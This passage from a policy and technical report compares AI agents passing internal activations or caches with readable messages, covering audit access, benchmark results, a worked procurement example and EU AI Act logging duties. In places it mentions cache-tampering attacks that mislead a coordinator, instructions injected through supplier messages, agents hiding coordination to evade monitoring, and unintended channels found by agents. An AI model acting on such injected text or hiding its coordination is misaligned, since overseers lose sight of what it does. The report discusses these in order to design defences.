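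If the weights are not public, only the model's developer, or someone it gives access to, can run these tests. METR's visits to OpenAI show that a company can let outsiders examine its records on site. To examine activations, however, visitors might have to use a reader that the company trained and tested itself, so they would also need time to measure the reader's errors on cases with known answers. Platforms that connect agents face the same limits. Kaur and colleagues expect a platform to have white-box access to the agents it hosts, but only to be able to observe and instruct agents that run elsewhere.

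The reliability of an integrity check depends on who holds the keys. In *KVMARK*, one operator derives every agent's key from a single secret, so anyone who has that secret can forge any agent's mark. HMAC has a similar weakness when the agents belong to rivals, because the sender and receiver share a key. If the courier denied having sent a cache, a matching code would not prove that it had, since the dispatcher could have computed the same code. The companies could instead use digital signatures, which the sender creates with a private key and anyone can check with a public one.

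Companies may also have good reasons to refuse access. The courier could black out its lowest price in a transcript before handing it over. But deleting entries from a cache may not remove the price, so the courier would have to trust the auditor with everything its agent had read.

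## Choosing between the two and combining them

Outsiders usually lack the access needed to audit activations, so it makes sense for agents to pass activations only within a group that one operator runs. Agents should send readable messages when they make a promise, deal with another organisation or need a person's approval.

### When passing activations pays

Liu finds that activations tend to be the better choice when four conditions all hold:

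- The agents are tightly coupled, as when a planner feeds directly into the agent that carries out the plan.
- The message is an intermediate one that the user doesn't need to see.
- The models share an internal representation, or someone can align them.
- Speed is a binding constraint.

Text is better when people need to read the exchange or oversee the work, or when the agents belong to different organisations. The audits of LatentMAS suggest a fifth condition for using activations, that the sender should have facts the receiver lacks.

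Liu also gives a formula for whether a transfer saves time:

```
time saved  >  setup + (size / bandwidth) + alignment + injection
```

Suppose a planner has read a 1,000-token report and could write a 100-token summary at 50 tokens per second. Passing its cache of the report saves the two seconds of writing, but the cache is about 147 megabytes. Copying it within one machine takes a few milliseconds. Sending it over a gigabit network takes 1.2 seconds, which leaves little time for the other three steps. Over a 20-megabit radio link, it takes about a minute.

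### HyLaT, a hybrid of text and vectors

*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use both channels in every response. An agent first feeds its last hidden state back into its input repeatedly to produce six vectors, which are meant to carry its reasoning. It then writes a short text with its answer or commitment.

Nobody knows in advance what the right vectors are, so the model can't learn them by copying examples. In the first stage of training, it processes each question in two versions, one where it writes out its reasoning before the answer and one where it produces six vectors instead. Besides rewarding correct answers, training pulls the hidden states of the vector version towards those of the written version at the token just before the answer. The written version has processed its reasoning by then, so the six vectors have to produce a similar effect. In the second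 stage, two agents discuss questions and learn to use each other's vectors. Without this stage, 22 per cent of responses had format errors.

The main test used Llama-3.2-1B, with three agents discussing each question for two rounds. Mou and colleagues trained two other versions on the same data for comparison. Averaged over eight sets of questions, the results were:

| Channel | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Time per question |
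|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 s |
| HyLaT (vectors and text) | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 s |
| Vectors only, until the final answer | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 s |

HyLaT is nearly as accurate as text and uses a seventh of the tokens. Its advantage over vectors alone is less certain, because more than half of it comes from one set of commonsense questions. On the three sets not used in training, HyLaT and the vectors-only version both averaged 38.3 per cent, while text averaged 40.6.

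HyLaT also stayed accurate when Mou and colleagues added moderate random noise to the vectors. They attribute this to the text, which still carried the answers. It could equally mean that the receivers made little use of the vectors. Giving the receivers vectors from a different question, as Zhang and Emu did with caches, would help distinguish these explanations.

An auditor would learn little from HyLaT's text. Three agents and two rounds make six responses per question, so each response averages 12 tokens. If that count includes the six vectors, only about six tokens of each response are readable, which is enough for "My answer is B" but not for a reason. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors remain opaque. They tested only models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and trained them mostly on question answering, so it is unclear how well the method would work for bargaining or making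 promises.

The system that Brito and Baquero attacked is also a hybrid, in which each specialist sends a short written statement along with its full cache. Without any attack, it answered 22 of 65 questions correctly (33.8 per cent), while agents using text answered 15 (23.1 per cent).

### A planner, two solvers and a supplier

Suppose that the delivery firm now has 100 robots and needs new batteries. Its planner reads 10,000 tokens of maintenance records. One solver works out how many batteries to buy, and the other works out when they must arrive. All three agents run the same open-weight model on one machine. The planner then orders from an outside supplier's agent, and a purchasing manager has to approve any order above 3,000 euros. The firm could assign the channels like this:

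| Link | Channel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planner to each solver | cache of the maintenance records | one operator, one model and a long shared input |
| Solver to solver | vectors, with any figures in text | the figures may affect the order |
| Each solver to planner | short text, such as "40 batteries" or "by 12 June" | the order depends on it |
| Planner to purchasing manager | text | a person has to approve |
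| Planner to supplier, and back | A2A messages with fields for quantity, price and date | each side makes a promise to another organisation |

The solvers haven't read the records, so the planner's cache gives them facts they lack and saves each of them from processing 10,000 tokens. The planner must not send that cache to the supplier, because it might reveal the highest price the firm would pay.

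The firm's software should take the quantity, price and date only from the written messages. If the first solver writes "40 batteries", the order is for 40, whatever its vectors contain. At 120 euros each, the order comes to 4,800 euros, so the software sends it to the manager. The firm has to write this approval rule itself. MCP lets a server request input from a user during a tool call, but Kang and Diponegoro point out that this feature doesn't refer a decision to a person when the risk is high or the agents' confidence is low.

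The written number doesn't show why the solver chose 40. The manager could ask the solver for a written explanation, but that might leave out what determined the number. It would be safer to rerun the planner and the solver with some of the battery faults removed from the records. If the solver still asks for 40, something other than those faults determined the number.

The supplier's messages carry a different risk because they might contain an instruction aimed at the planner. If the planner then passed on its cache, the instruction could influence the solvers without appearing in any message sent to them. Liu lists such contamination as a recurring failure of these systems and recommends that they be able to fall back on text. The firm could reduce the risk by giving the planner only the price, quantity and date from the supplier's offer.

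This case doesn't meet Liu's condition about speed, because the firm doesn't need to order batteries within a second. For a single order, the planner could just as well write the solvers a summary. Passing caches would be worth the engineering only if the firm did this kind of planning very often, with long records that several agents needed each time.

### Should agents have to communicate readably?

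Some readers will want a general rule that agents must communicate in a form people can read. The argument for one has three premises:

1. Without a rule, important coordination between agents would go unread.
2. Someone can enforce the rule.
3. The cost of the rule is acceptable.
4. Agents should therefore have to communicate readably.

Several researchers support something close to premise 1. Mou and colleagues write that answers, commitments and final decisions "must remain interpretable to both agents and human observers". Reid and colleagues list failures that threaten human oversight, including communication that drifts "beyond human legibility" and agents that hide their coordination to evade monitoring.

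The most serious objection to premise 1 is that readable messages can give false assurance. The important coordination may go unread, and people who have a clear transcript may stop looking for it. Brito and Baquero call written statements "useful audit hooks", but found that a statement could look normal while the cache sent with it had been altered to mislead the coordinator. A rule that hybrids could satisfy with a few words of text would be especially likely to give false assurance. Text alone has a milder form of the problem, since models often fail to mention in their written reasoning a hint that changed their answer.

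This objection is strong against the claim that readable messages reveal why agents act, but much weaker for promises. If the supplier's agent writes "40 batteries by 12 June", the firm can compare that with what arrives, whatever the agent was computing when it wrote the message.

The problem with premise 2 is that a company could follow such a rule without making anything easier to understand. Software can write out a cache as a long string of letters and digits, which is technically text. The rule would therefore need to test whether an outsider, or an independently built model, can understand the message. A company could also merge its agents. Liu describes a method, Latent Agents, that trains a debate between several agents into a single model. The debate then takes place inside that model, where a rule about messages between agents doesn't apply.

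It is harder for two organisations to avoid the rule by merging their agents. Each also keeps its own copy of what the other sent and can refuse or report a message it can't read, so enforcement between organisations is realistic. Inside one company, a regulator would have to inspect the software, and agents might still find channels nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Competitive pressure is the main threat to premise 3. In the HyLaT experiment, agents restricted to text generated 433 more tokens per question than the hybrid. A company that handles a million such questions a day would generate 433 million extra tokens daily, and its customers would wait longer. If the rule were voluntary, a company that followed it would have these disadvantages against rivals that did not. Reid and colleagues similarly see gaps in the governance of agents in general that markets and voluntary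 standards fail to close. Competitive pressure is therefore a reason to make the rule binding, although companies might then move the work to countries without one.

A narrower rule would be much less burdensome. HyLaT used only 15 more tokens per question than the version with vectors alone, although it took twice as long. A useful record would need more text than HyLaT's, including at least the terms of each promise, but companies would have to produce it only for promises, dealings with other organisations and decisions that need approval. Enforcement is also easiest at these points, and false assurance does the least harm there. The case for banning activations inside a single company is considerably weaker.

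Liu recommends text where human review or organisational boundaries matter most, and calls hybrids "a first-class design point rather than a temporary compromise". Like Liu, Mou and colleagues address designers. Reid and colleagues say they make no policy recommendations. None of these researchers proposes a legal ban on passing activations.

### What law and official guidance require

The most specific legal duty is in the European Union's AI Act. European Commission's *Article 12* gives the wording, under which high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to trace how the system functioned, to a degree that suits its purpose. In particular, they must record events that help to:

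- identify situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- monitor the system after it goes on the market
- monitor its operation by the organisation that uses it

These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them that July. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants (Annex III of the Act), and from 2 August 2028 to systems in certain products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I).

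Article 12 would probably not apply to the firm's planner and solvers, because ordering batteries is unlikely to count as a high-risk use. It probably would apply if the same three agents ranked job applicants.

Article 12 doesn't mention messages between agents or require logs to be in ordinary language. A system could therefore pass activations and still record events automatically, for example by logging the time of each transfer, the two agents, the model version and a code computed from the cache. This would probably satisfy the first sentence of the article, but it's doubtful that it would provide enough traceability. If the ranking agents began to reject older applicants, a list of transfers would show that they had communicated, but not that age had influenced the ranking. Stored inputs and the ability to rerun the agents would make a much stronger case for compliance, as would a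 written reason for each ranking.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A cache could not replace any of these entries, but agents could still pass activations as long as the system recorded the entries separately.

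*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading, under which logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and high-risk AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A record of cache transfers alone would then clearly fall short. This interpretation is not settled law, and it would need some adapting for agents that communicate only with each other, since the paper is about work between people and AI.

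Technical standards could settle some of these questions. The European Commission describes such standards as voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty", because they help companies understand what they need to do and help authorities know what to check. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline and were still working on the standards in spring 2026. Until they finish, a company that passes activations in a high-risk system has to judge for itself how much its logs must reveal.

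The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2026, is official but non-binding guidance on multi-agent systems, and the government states that it signals no commitment to a course of action. Still, activations are illegible to people from the start, so a company that relied on them without a way to interpret them would have the problem the framework warns about. It could fix this most easily if it ran every agent itself, because it could then add readable messages or reruns without anyone else's consent.

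The agent protocols are even more permissive, since neither A2A nor MCP requires message content to be understandable to a person. Kang and Diponegoro note that broader frameworks, including the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, require auditability, human oversight and accountability. A company subject to such a framework could therefore comply fully with A2A and still have no record its auditor could use.
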